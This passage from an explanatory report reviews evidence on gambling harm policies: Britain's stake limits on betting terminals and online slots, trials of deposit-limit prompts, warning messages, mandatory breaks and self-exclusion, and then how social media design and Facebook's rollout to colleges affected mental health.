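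The high rate of other mental health conditions among Ontario's emergency patients does not show that the harm was confined to people who were already vulnerable. As in the worked example in the first section, the same proportion of patients could have had these conditions before the market opened. Heavy losses can also cause depression or drinking.

Age is better evidence that online betting harmed people who didn't already have a gambling problem. Americans aged 18 to 29 in early 2026 were about 10 to 21 when the Supreme Court ruled in 2018. Few of them could have had a long-standing gambling problem for an app to make worse, yet diagnoses in this age group more than doubled. In Ontario, the largest increase was among males aged 10 to 29, a group that includes boys too young to bet legally. Taylor and colleagues also found that legalising online betting led people to start gambling.

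Some of these young men might have developed problems with casino games or slot machines if betting apps had never existed. But if apps had only changed which product harmed them, total visits and helpline contacts would not have risen so much. Mobile betting most likely made relapse easier for people with existing problems and also caused problems for young men who would otherwise have avoided them. These new problems probably account for much of the increase among the young. Many of the men who developed them may still have been more susceptible than their peers, but no study here has followed the same people from before legalisation to find out.

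## Britain's stake limits on betting terminals and online slots

Britain has mostly limited the stake, the amount a player can bet on one round, whereas Norway limits how much a customer can lose. A stake limit slows heavy losses, but a player who bets the maximum can start another round.

### Roulette in betting shops

Fixed-odds betting terminals are gaming machines in British betting shops, and simulated roulette is their most popular game. They became common from 2001, after a tax change made games with small profit margins more attractive to bookmakers. *FOB-Ts in British betting shops* (Forrest and McHale, 2017) traces the rules to a 2003 agreement between the bookmakers and their regulator, which allowed up to four machines per shop, a maximum stake of £100 and one spin every 20 seconds. By the time of the report, shops had 34,684 terminals and earned more from them than from betting.

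The same terminals offer slot games, with a maximum stake of £2 but a round as often as every 2.5 seconds. The table shows what someone would lose on average by always betting the maximum at full speed. In single-zero roulette, the house keeps an average of 1/37 of the money bet, or 2.7%. The slot figures are based on an assumed 10%, as in the earlier example of one minute of play.

| Game on the terminal | Maximum stake | Shortest round | Most a player can bet in an hour | Average loss in an hour |
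|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 20 seconds | £18,000 | £486 |
| Roulette since April 2019 | £2 | 20 seconds | £360 | £10 |
| Slot games | £2 | 2.5 seconds | £2,880 | £288 |

Hardly anyone played like this. Roulette players averaged about 37 seconds per spin, and more than half of roulette-only sessions ended in a win or a loss of less than £5. But almost 200,000 sessions a week ended in a loss of more than £100. In health surveys from 2012, 7.2% of people who used gaming machines in betting shops were problem gamblers, compared with about 0.6% of all adults.

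### The £50 rule

From 6 April 2015, anyone who wanted to stake more than £50 on a terminal had to log in to an account with verified contact details or get approval from shop staff. The government hoped that account statements and conversations with staff would help players stay in control. The maximum stake was still £100, so the rule made it harder to stake more than £50 but did not prohibit it.

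Most players avoided the restriction on stakes above £50 by betting £50 or slightly less. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) reported in *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (2016) that the share of sessions with at least one stake above £50 fell from between 6% and 7% to less than 2%. Over the first 26 weeks, players staked £5.4 billion less in bets above £50 than in the same weeks of 2014. But they staked £4.4 billion more in bets between £40 and £50, and £0.5 billion more in bets below £40, so the total fell by only about 2%. The department's summary gives larger figures, £6.2 billion and £5.1 billion, which appear to cover 30 weeks.

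DCMS could not tell whether these players had gained control or were just avoiding registration. They showed little sign of thinking longer about each bet, since the average time per roulette spin barely changed. Staff approved high stakes in only about 1% of sessions, so the rule led to few of the conversations the government wanted.

Forrest and McHale had data up to October 2016, long enough to see how players adapted. At first, extra bets of £50 or less replaced about 70% of the money that people had stopped staking in bets above £50, and after 18 months they replaced all of it. Weekly roulette stakes above £50 were £153 million lower than just before the rule, while those between £30 and £50 were £159 million higher.

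Betting the same money in smaller amounts takes longer. The average session lengthened from 9.8 to 10.8 minutes, about 4% above the earlier trend, and more sessions lasted over 45 minutes. In a survey of loyalty card holders, most people who staked more than £50 were problem gamblers. The rule therefore probably lengthened play among people already at high risk.

A lower stake limit can also encourage riskier bets. Forrest and McHale give the example of a player who wants a chance to collect £200 from one spin. If he can stake £100, he can bet that the number will be even, with a 51.3% chance of losing everything. If he can stake only £50 at a time, he has to spread each stake over nine single numbers to have a chance at the same £200, and he has a 57.3% chance of losing both £50 stakes.

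The terminals did not record how players spread their bets, so no one could check directly whether this happened. Sessions with losses in the hundreds of pounds became 6% to 8% more common after the rule, but they had already been increasing. Forrest and McHale concluded that the rule had failed to reduce harm but had not clearly increased it.

### The cut to £2

On 1 April 2019 the maximum stake for roulette and similar games on the terminals fell from £100 to £2, according to the Gambling Commission's *Impact of B2 stake change*. This limit was much harder to work around, because someone can replace a £100 bet with two £50 bets in under a minute, but fifty £2 bets take at least 16 minutes. A low limit had also reduced losses in the Australian experiment that Harris and Griffiths reviewed.

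The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) cover the first year of the £2 limit. Revenue, meaning customers' net losses, fell by 99% for roulette and the other games under the new limit, from about £1.2 billion to £12 million. But betting shops' revenue from all machine games fell by only 41%, from about £1.8 billion to £1.1 billion.

The difference between the two falls is about £400 million, so other machine games, mainly slots, made up for roughly a third of the shops' lost revenue. Slot games on the terminals had been growing for years, so not all of this was substitution. Still, players had an obvious reason to switch. The Independent's *Major flaws revealed in government's attempt to tackle 'crack cocaine' gambling machines* reported that they could lose money as quickly on the slot games at £2 a round as on roulette at £50.

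Online gambling revenue rose by £426 million in the same year, but it was already growing, and the totals don't show how many of the new customers came from betting shops. The government had expected £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion lost on the terminals each year to move to other gambling, so that total losses would fall by £500 million. Losses on all gambling except lotteries actually fell by about £480 million. The forecast may have been this close partly by luck, since the pandemic closed betting shops for the last 11 days of the year and other forms of gambling were changing too.

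Later figures suggest that people use the terminals less often but don't lose less each time. In early 2026, customers lost an average of £12.48 per session on betting-shop machines, compared with about £9 in late 2016, before adjusting for inflation. They also played 132 rounds per session, up from 55, as one would expect if they had moved from roulette to slots. The 2026 figures imply about 1.7 million sessions a week, less than half the 2016 number. But they cover only the largest companies, and the pandemic also reduced the number of shops, so the stake limit accounts for only part of that decline.

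### Shop closures and harm

Britain had 7,681 betting shops in March 2020, 639 fewer than a year earlier. The number had been falling before the stake limit. It dropped to 6,462 by March 2021, according to the Gambling Commission, but by then the pandemic had disrupted the whole industry. The consultancy KPMG, in a report commissioned by bookmakers, had predicted 4,500 closures. Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2022), a blog critical of the limit, put actual closures at around half that, still far more than the few hundred that the campaigner Matt Zarb-Cousin had predicted.

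Zarb-Cousin (2020) blames the early closures on bookmakers moving shop customers to more profitable online gambling. The stake limit would have given them more reason to do so. If customers did move online, closing shops made terminals less available but did not necessarily reduce how much those customers gambled.

Evidence about harm is much weaker than evidence about spending. When the limit took effect, The Independent reported that DCMS had no plans to evaluate it, which the gambling researcher Heather Wardle called "deeply concerning". One indirect measure, a count of violence in betting shops, fell by 38% to 1,803, according to The Christian Institute's *FOBT cuts lead to drop in betting shop violence*. The fall is too large for shop closures alone to explain, and it suggests that fewer people were losing large sums in shops. But the count would miss people who lost the same money on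 their phones at home, where there are no shop workers to threaten.

The regulator is now setting rules for the machines' other features. *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) describes the rules, which cover the category of machines that includes betting-shop terminals. New machines must have time and loss limits and show how much the player has won or lost overall. They cannot have turbo modes, which speed up the game, or "slam-stop" buttons, which end a spin early. Existing machines are exempt, so the effect will depend on how quickly shops replace them.

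### Limits on online slots

Until 2025 Britain had no legal maximum stake for any online gambling. The Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance* sets out the current limits for slots. Adults aged 25 and over have been limited to £5 a spin since 9 April 2025, and those aged 18 to 24 to £2 a spin since 21 May 2025. The limit covers the whole spin up to its final result, so a company can't take £5 at the start and ask for more halfway through. Online roulette and blackjack have no such limit.

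The limits prevent someone from losing hundreds of pounds on one spin, but a person can still lose that much in an evening. With the 2.5-second minimum between online spins, a person can bet up to £7,200 an hour at £5 a spin, or £2,880 at £2. If a slot game keeps 10% of stakes, the average loss at £5 a spin is £720 an hour, more than on the old terminals with £100 roulette. If it keeps 5%, the average loss is £360 an hour.

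Few spins were above the limits before they took effect. DCMS's *Government response to consultation* (2024) reports that only 0.06% of more than 70 billion spins in the year to March 2023 had stakes above £5. One large company, Flutter, had set its own maximum of £10 in 2021. Spins above the limits make up a larger share of the money staked than of the number of spins, because one £20 spin stakes as much as 100 spins at 20p.

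In industry data submitted to the government, 20% of customers staked more than £5 at least once a year, but only 0.7% of those aged 25 and over did so on most of their spins. A cap could therefore stop many people from raising their stakes in a bad moment, such as when chasing a loss, while rarely affecting their ordinary play.

The evidence about who needs a limit is mixed. Companies rated an unusually large share of high stakers as high-risk, but even the customers they rated high-risk mostly played at low stakes. DCMS chose a lower limit for young adults because they have higher rates of gambling harm and may be more willing to take risks, although they staked similar amounts to older adults.

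### The first year of data

The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026), which covers the largest online companies, compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, the last full quarter before the limits.

| Online slots | January to March 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £773 million | Up 12% |
| Spins | 25.1 billion | Up 7% |
| Average monthly active accounts | 4.8 million | Up 6% |
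| Sessions | 202 million | Up 18% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 8.9 million | Down 12% |
| Share of sessions longer than an hour | 4.4% | Down from 5.9% |
| Average session length | 15 minutes | Down 2 minutes |
| Average revenue per session | £3.82 | Down from £4.01 |

Press reports that slot revenue rose while long sessions fell are therefore correct. The Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026) shows the same pattern in October to December 2025, when revenue rose 10% and long sessions fell 16% from a year earlier. Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* that revenue from all online casino games, including slots, rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion over the full financial year.

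The fall in long sessions may not be real. The Commission warns that, during the year, some companies changed how they measure session length. If someone plays for 40 minutes, stops for ten and plays for another 40, a company that used to count one 90-minute session might now count two 40-minute sessions. The number of long sessions would then fall without any change in play. This would also explain why sessions rose by 18% while spins rose by only 7%.

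Total playing time is a better guide because it depends less on where companies divide one session from the next. Multiplying the number of sessions by their average length gives an increase of about 4%, but the published averages are rounded, so the true change could be anywhere from a small fall to a rise of around 11%. These figures give little sign that customers as a whole spent much less time on slots.

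The rise in revenue is more reliable. About half came from a 6% increase in active accounts, and most of the rest from a 5% increase in the average loss per spin, from 2.9p to 3.1p. Spins per account rose by about 1%. The loss per spin may have risen because people placed larger bets within the limit or chose games that keep a bigger share of stakes, and inflation would also push up spending. The average loss per active account rose from about £51 to £54 a month.

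Revenue from slots might have grown faster without the limits, so its rise does not prove that they failed. Revenue had also kept rising after Britain slowed online slots and changed their design in 2021. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found that stakes, spin speeds and session lengths fell after those changes, with no sizeable move to other gambling products.

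The totals also do not show who lost the money. Imagine 100 customers, one of whom loses £1,000 a month while the others lose £20 each. If the heaviest loser cuts back to £600 and the others each lose £28, revenue rises by 13% even though the worst loss has fallen by 40%. Revenue could also fall because casual players leave, even as the heaviest players lose more. The published totals combine all ages, so they cannot be used to judge the £2 limit for young adults.

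Companies contacted customers about their gambling 5.2 million times in the latest quarter, 32% more than a year earlier. Most of these contacts were automated, and several companies had changed the software that triggers them, so the increase isn't evidence of more harm.

### The official evaluation

The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) is evaluating the stake limits along with several other recent gambling reforms. It is using surveys, interviews, diaries kept by young gamblers and data from several companies. The Gambling Commission promises a report by the end of 2026 (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Evaluation update*), but NatCen's findings had not appeared by early December.

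The most useful evidence would come from tracking individual customers. If people who often staked more than £5 before April 2025 lost less afterwards, while similar people who never exceeded £5 did not, the limit would be the likely reason. Researchers would still need to check whether the first group was gambling elsewhere. Without such a comparison, they will find it hard to separate the effects of the stake limits from those of other changes in the same period, including new checks on customers' finances and new marketing rules. The Commission ended its quarterly data series with the March 2026 figures, so the series will not help much in measuring later effects.

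### Unlicensed sites

Gambling companies often argue that strict limits drive customers to illegal websites, and respondents to the government's consultation gave the same warning about limits on slot stakes. This is plausible because an unlicensed site can offer £100 spins at any speed. Customers who move to one could lose money faster than before, without the protections that licensed companies must provide.

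Illegal sites do attract people with serious gambling problems. *UKGC Study* (2026), an article on the trade site Gambling.com, reports a Gambling Commission study that used bank records to find people who had repeatedly paid illegal sites. Of this group, 91% had also used licensed companies. Forty-five percent scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, compared with 2.4% of all British adults in the 2025 survey mentioned earlier.

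Most of them were therefore gambling illegally as well as in the licensed market. That is compatible with the industry's argument, because someone could play licensed slots at £5 and go to an illegal site for larger bets. But people could also have used illegal sites for bonuses or other games, or because licensed companies had restricted their accounts. The figures do not show whether the stake limits led anyone to start using illegal sites.

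Licensed slots grew, so a mass move to illegal sites is unlikely, but a small one is possible. If 0.7% of active slot accounts belonged to people who staked more than £5 on most spins, that would be about 34,000 accounts. All of them could have moved to illegal sites while the total number of licensed accounts still rose. In that case, the limits could protect many customers from occasional large bets but push some of the heaviest players towards more dangerous sites, as Norway's loss limits may have done. Bank records for the same people before and after April 2025 could show how many moved.

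## Limits gamblers set for themselves, on-screen messages and self-exclusion

Britain's stake limits apply to every customer, but gambling companies offer other tools that leave the decision to the gambler. A deposit limit caps the money a customer can pay into an account in a day, week or month. Self-exclusion bars the customer from gambling for a chosen period. Companies also show messages and impose short pauses during play to prompt people to think about whether to continue.

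### Prompts to set a deposit limit

Few customers set a deposit limit unprompted. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which 1.31% had done so. Many people think such tools are only for gamblers with problems, according to *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool*.

*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested whether asking people to set a limit reduces their losses. Paf, a publicly governed gambling company from Finland's Åland Islands, randomly assigned new customers to see a prompt at one of three moments or not at all. Customers could decline, or choose a limit of any size. The researchers analysed 90 days of gambling by 4,328 customers who mainly played online slots. Paf kept the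 sums confidential, so the last column uses a scale on which the median loss for the whole sample is 100.

| When customers saw the prompt | Set a limit | Lost money overall | Median loss among those who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | 79.2% | 193 |
| While registering | 45.0% | 79.1% | 196 |
| Before their first deposit | 38.8% | 80.5% | 180 |
| After their first deposit | 21.9% | 77.5% | 180 |

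The prompt at registration made customers about seven times as likely to set a limit, but they did not lose measurably less. The most active tenth of customers showed no clear difference either.

Ivanova and colleagues randomised the prompt, not the limit itself, so this doesn't show that limits are useless. The prompts led only about 29% of customers to set a limit they would not have set anyway. If a limit cut those customers' losses by 20%, the average loss across everyone who saw a prompt would fall by about 6%. The trial was too small to detect that, since its results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 7% rise. For the most active tenth of customers, the range is from a 30% fall to a 56% rise. Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral position, and the research council of Svenska Spel, Sweden's state-owned gambling company, funded Magnusson's.

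### Who sets a limit

People who set limits differ from people who do not, so comparing the two groups can make limits look harmful or helpful. Among Paf customers who saw no prompt to set a limit and lost money, those who set one and kept it lost about 2.8 times as much as those who set none. Among customers prompted during registration, those who set a limit and kept it lost about a third less than those who set none. Without a prompt, people probably sought out limits because they were already losing heavily. The prompt also drew in cautious customers, many of whom would have lost little anyway.

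Comparing each person's gambling before and after they set a limit is better but does not remove the problem. Heirene and Gainsbury, in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, studied 26,560 regular customers of four Australian betting sites, all of whom had earlier declined to set a limit. The companies randomly chose which customers received messages about deposit limits. Within five days, 0.71% of the customers who were sent a message set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who were not, or about one additional limit for every 160 people contacted.

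Customers who set a limit then reduced their bets and losses more than a comparison group who set none, but only if they had previously bet low or moderate amounts. This second comparison was not randomized. Someone who sets a limit has often just decided to gamble less, and might have done so without the tool. They might also have moved some of their betting to another site. Responsible Wagering Australia, which represents betting companies, partly funded the study.

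It is also hard to tell whether phone calls to gamblers help. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,420 high-risk customers who spoke to the operator, Svenska Spel, with 1,504 whom it could not reach. In the next four weeks, 10% of those who spoke to the company set limits, compared with 5% of those it could not reach, and 11% excluded themselves, compared with 8%. The calls may have helped, but people who talk to a gambling company about their losses may also have been more ready to change. Some of the paper's authors worked for Svenska Spel.

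### The amounts on the screen

British gambling sites have typically offered a menu of deposit limits from £5 to thousands of pounds, sometimes more than £100,000. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research consultancy, suspected that the large amounts led people to choose high limits. In spring 2020 it invited 45,000 bet365 customers who had no limit to set one, and 1,731 (4%) did. Customers who saw a menu of smaller amounts set limits 45% lower than those who saw the usual menu, and customers who typed an amount into an empty box set limits 46% lower.

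Over 30 days, customers deposited an average of £446 with the usual menu, £426 with the smaller amounts and £361 with the empty box. These differences were not statistically significant, partly because so few people took part. A lower limit also has no direct effect unless it is below what the person would otherwise deposit, so a cut from £2,000 to £1,000 does not restrict someone who deposits £400 a month. GambleAware, a British gambling charity, funded the trial.

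Requiring everyone to choose a limit may not make the limits lower. In an online experiment with 2,114 adults, BIT found that people chose an average of £80 when they had to enter an amount and £77 when they could leave the box empty. When the limit started at £50 and people could change it, the average fell to £62, or £57 if changing it took an extra step. These people were answering a survey, so the experiment does not show whether the starting amount affects losses.

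More elaborate designs can discourage people from setting limits. BIT tried to strengthen bet365 customers' commitment to their limits with new screens that gave them more to read and more choices to make. Fewer customers set a limit, although there was some sign that those who did chose lower amounts (BIT, 2021).

### Slogans and pop-up messages

From 2014 to 2021, British gambling companies' main safer gambling message was "when the fun stops, stop". According to *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, the industry's Senet Group variously described the slogan as telling people to give up for the day, calm down or think again. *Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" safer gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) found no credible protective effect on sports bets or online roulette. *‘Out of sight, out of mind’* notes that in one condition people who saw the slogan gambled more.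 The British Academy and the Swiss National Science Foundation were among the funders.

The industry switched to the slogan "take time to think" in October 2021. In *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues gave 2,278 online gamblers a £5 bonus for completing a typing task and let them keep the money or bet it on roulette. One group saw no slogan, another saw it on the screen throughout, and a third also had to close a pop-up showing it before playing. The slogan had no credible effect on the share of their money that people bet, how fast they played, how many spins they made or their interest in a support service.

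Pop-ups had seemed promising because *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) had pooled earlier studies that pointed to short-term effects. The "take time to think" experiment, funded by the University of Warwick, had at least a 79% chance of detecting a change of six percentage points in the share of money bet, but it could easily have missed a small effect.

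More specific messages can change what people intend to do. In *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025) showed 4,532 British gamblers a mock gambling site. Messages that presented safety tools as normal for everyone raised the average stated likelihood of taking protective steps from 21.1% to 24.5%. The increase came from people with no sign of a gambling problem. Those who scored 1 or more on a short version of the Problem Gambling Severity Index already reported a higher likelihood, 32.7%, and no message raised it significantly.

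People who saw any message were also about twice as likely to leave the mock site without choosing a game (16% compared with 8%). But those who chose a game staked as much as people who saw no message. Participants had come to take a survey and had no real money at risk, so leaving was easier for them than it would be for someone who had logged in to gamble. Regulatory settlements, paid through the Gambling Commission, funded the trial.

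*Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (Arshad, Lakew and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with real gambling. Norsk Tipping randomly assigned 18,981 new casino customers to see a 49-second video about how casino games work, answer a three-question quiz on the same topics, or do neither. One question asked whether a run of losses makes a win more likely. When the lesson was voluntary, 7.1% finished the video and 23.6% finished the quiz. When customers had to complete it before playing, at least 98% finished.

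Over the next 12 weeks, customers who received the lessons gambled as much as those who did not, and were no more likely to use limits or other safety tools. Almost everyone who had to complete a lesson before playing did so, and they gambled no less than customers who saw no lesson, so unfinished lessons cannot fully explain the result. Some customers may already have known the facts, and people who gamble to escape their worries may not care much about the odds. Norsk Tipping ran the experiment as part of its normal business, and a commissioned research contract paid for Arshad's work.

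### Short breaks during play

A forced break could interrupt the trance-like state that some machine players describe, but it could also increase the urge to play. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a theory that habitual behaviour creates a drive to finish it once started, so an interruption is unpleasant and strengthens the urge.

Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2015), in *Breaks in Play*, tested breaks without warning messages. They had 141 university students play simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, then take no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Longer breaks increased craving. This is a reason for caution, but a student in a laboratory is in a very different situation from a regular gambler who is losing money.

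In *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour*, a three-minute break made people bet more slowly during a run of losses but did not make them stop sooner.

*The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) studied real gamblers on Norwegian terminals that forced a 90-second break after an hour of play. These players spent more over the next 24 hours than similar players who had stopped just before the hour. This first seemed to support the worry, but people who play past an hour are probably heavier gamblers to begin with, so the break may not have caused the difference.

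*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment that avoided this problem by randomly assigning 23,234 Norsk Tipping customers to a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes after an hour of online play. After the 15-minute break, people chose to stay away for disproportionately longer, and they did not bet more when they returned. Most of the effect disappeared once the company went back to 90-second breaks for everyone.

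Long breaks don't seem to make people gamble more, although the experiment did not measure craving. Every participant had some kind of break, so the experiment cannot show whether a 90-second break is better than none. The research team had ties to neccton, a company that sells player-protection software.

### Self-exclusion

Gamblers can self-exclude from a single casino or website, or from every licensed company in a country. Sweden introduced a national register, Spelpaus, in January 2019. It covers licensed gambling both online and in person, and people can exclude themselves for one, three, six or twelve months, according to *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*. In *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, Håkansson and Komzia (2023) surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year and found that 9% had self-excluded.

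Many people who exclude themselves from gambling continue to gamble. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, an earlier survey of online gamblers in Sweden, 38% of those who had self-excluded said they had gambled during their exclusion. The paper also cites a review of casino-run programmes, in which 8% to 55% of people returned to the casinos that had excluded them and 12% to 75% gambled elsewhere. *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden* found that 61% of self-excluded people reported gambling at a later survey. Complete abstinence is even less common over long periods. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites a study of people who had excluded themselves for life, on average 6.1 years earlier, and only 13% of them had not gambled since.

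Surveys of current gamblers exaggerate how often self-exclusion fails, because they leave out people who excluded themselves and stopped. Counting everyone who gambles again as a failure also puts people who buy one lottery ticket in the same group as those who return to heavy losses. One study in *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* found that 20.5% of excluded people had stopped gambling completely and another 66.5% had cut down.

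These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from exclusion, because people often exclude themselves after an especially bad period and some would have cut down anyway. However, gambling fell by a similar amount among people who were excluded involuntarily. This suggests that exclusion helps even those who have not decided to stop, although they too may have been gambling unusually heavily beforehand. Evidence on long-term effects is scarce.

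### Informed choice or compulsory limits

Many gambling companies have followed the Reno model, which relies on informed choice and voluntary tools and tries not to interfere with recreational players. Its supporters can point out that most gamblers avoid serious harm and that no single cap suits everyone, since a £500 monthly loss that is trivial for some people means missed rent for others. Customers who choose their own limits can base them on what they can afford to lose.

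Supporters of compulsory limits reply that people who are losing control are the least able to choose a sensible limit and keep to it. *Limit-setting in online gambling* argues from a public health perspective that measures covering everyone should take priority, with extra help for people at higher risk.

According to *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, Delfabbro and King reviewed the evidence on voluntary and compulsory limits and concluded that voluntary limits may work better alongside other tools, such as self-exclusion. They also thought Norway's experience suggested that compulsory limits might be the only effective way to reduce harm from excessive gambling, but warned that high-risk gamblers could move to less regulated companies.

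Gamblers do not always resent compulsory limits. After Norsk Tipping introduced a monthly loss limit, about four-fifths of 2,352 customers surveyed viewed it positively, though the survey probably missed many of the people who disliked the limit enough to leave. Ivanova and colleagues, however, cite earlier surveys in which online gamblers found compulsory limits patronising.

The trials are good evidence against relying on slogans and short lessons, and they show that prompting people to set limits does not by itself reduce losses by much. They support compulsory limits less directly, because none of them gave randomly chosen customers a cap they could not remove. Ivanova and colleagues call for a trial that assigns people a compulsory limit of a specified size. Until someone runs one, the case for compulsion depends mainly on natural experiments such as Norway's and on the Australian experiment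 in which a $1 maximum bet reduced losses. A government can also set a ceiling for everyone and let people choose a lower limit.

### What makes a limit hard to avoid

A limit can only help if it is below what a person would otherwise spend. About one in five British gambling accounts has a deposit limit, according to BIT, but more than a third of those limits are above £50,000. Someone with a limit that high could lose their savings without reaching it.

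A limit also has to take effect immediately and be hard to reverse. Paf applied a lower limit at once and made customers wait seven days for a higher one, but the message they received on reaching their limit included a link to change it. Among customers who set a limit while registering, 47% reached it at least once and 31% raised or removed it. Those who raised or removed it lost about twice as much as customers who had never set one.

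A waiting period helps if the urge to gamble passes, but some people just wait until it ends. One gambler quoted in *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* described waiting three weeks and then raising the limit again. Companies can also weaken limits. *What do they say they are doing*, an analysis of Swedish gambling companies' plans for protecting customers, found that the companies often let customers exceed a limit if the customers said they could afford it.

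Time limits can be just as weak. Gaming machines in Quebec make players choose between 15 and 60 minutes, but when the time runs out, they can choose another period and continue (*Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions*).

Finally, a limit needs to cover every company a person could use. In 2020 Sweden temporarily imposed a weekly deposit limit on online casino gambling. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* (Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg, 2022) reports a survey of 619 Svenska Spel customers. Of those who knew the limit had affected them, 39% thought it had reduced their gambling. But many had moved to other companies. Two of the three authors worked for Svenska Spel, which had an interest in whether its customers left.

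BIT recommends a single deposit limit that applies across all licensed companies. This would stop someone who reaches the limit on one site from depositing more on another. It would not cover unlicensed sites, which also undermine national self-exclusion registers. Governments need other measures to restrict those sites, such as Norway's ban on payments to them.

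## Access to social media and limits on its use

Social media companies also let users set limits for themselves and later ignore them, but people who overuse these services mainly lose time. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song note in *Digital addiction* (2026) that more than 5 billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day.

Harm from lost time is harder to judge than harm from lost money. An hour of scrolling can be harmful, enjoyable or both, so researchers ask people about their mood and mental health, or whether they use social media more than they want to. The American Psychiatric Association's manual includes gambling disorder but has no diagnosis of social media addiction.

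### What keeps people scrolling

Endless scroll loads more posts as a user nears the bottom of the page, so the page never ends. Like the slot machine button that repeats the last bet, it lets the user continue with one small movement. Autoplay starts another video when one finishes, as auto-play on an online slot starts the next spin without a button press.

Social media notifications bring back people who have stopped using the app. A slot machine in a pub can't do this. The closest match in gambling is the bonus a betting app offers to a customer who has not bet for a week.

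Most platforms also choose posts for each user based on what that person has watched or liked before. Some posts are dull and others are delightful, so users always have a reason to check the next one, much as the next spin of a slot machine might win. A 2026 California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026), refers to internal communications in which people at social media companies compared their products to slot machines.

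A slot machine player eventually runs out of money, but scrolling through social media is free. A session can continue until the user decides to stop, falls asleep or has to do something else.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages until September 2006, when anyone could join. At first, students needed an email address from a college on Facebook's list, so those at other colleges had to wait even if they wanted an account. Nearly everyone joined where it was available, and by September 2005 the first 100 colleges had about 86 users for every 100 undergraduates.

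Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this staggered arrival as a natural experiment. They worked out when Facebook reached 775 colleges, mostly by using archived copies of its front page. They matched these dates to more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that gained access with the change at other colleges, as researchers did with American states that legalised betting.

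Braghieri and colleagues estimate that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and that the share of students with depression rose from 25% to 27%. At a college with 10,000 students, that would be about 200 more students with depression.

Colleges about to get Facebook were not already trending worse than the others. The effect grew the longer students had access, so there was no sign of adaptation within the two and a half years the study could examine. However, only about 37% of students answered the survey, and it did not ask whether they used Facebook. The estimate therefore includes any effect on students who stayed off the site while their friends joined.

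The study comes close to the test proposed in the first section, which was to measure harm in each group before and after access changed. Braghieri and colleagues predicted each student's risk of mental illness from traits that Facebook could not change, such as age, sex and race, and divided students into five groups by that risk. Symptoms tended to worsen more in the groups at higher risk. Diagnosis and treatment of depression rose about four times as much in the highest-risk fifth as in the lowest. The rises in most of the other groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

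Wider access therefore seems to have done the most harm to people who were already susceptible. But the prediction of who was susceptible was crude, because two women of the same age and race can have very different risks. The study therefore cannot show that resilient students escaped harm.

Mental health also worsened more among students who lived off campus, did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, or had credit card debt or a part-time job. Braghieri and colleagues think these students were more likely to compare their lives unfavourably with what they saw on Facebook. They found no significant evidence that the harm came from losing control of internet use. If the harm comes from comparison, a law against autoplay would do little to reduce it. The study is good evidence about access to an early social network, but weak evidence about the endless video feeds that came later.

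### Different effects in different teenagers

An average can hide large differences between people, so Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) examined the effect of social media on each teenager separately. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, the Dutch researchers asked teenagers six times a day for a week how they felt and whether they had been using social media. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46% felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

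A larger study, *Social Media Use and Adolescents’ Well-Being* (2024), drew on 34,930 answers from 387 adolescents over three weeks, or about 90 each. It covered private messaging as well as scrolling. In its preprint, 45% of the adolescents showed no effect, 28% only negative effects and 26% only positive ones. Many teenagers were unaffected in both studies, but the share who felt worse was nearly three times as large in the second.

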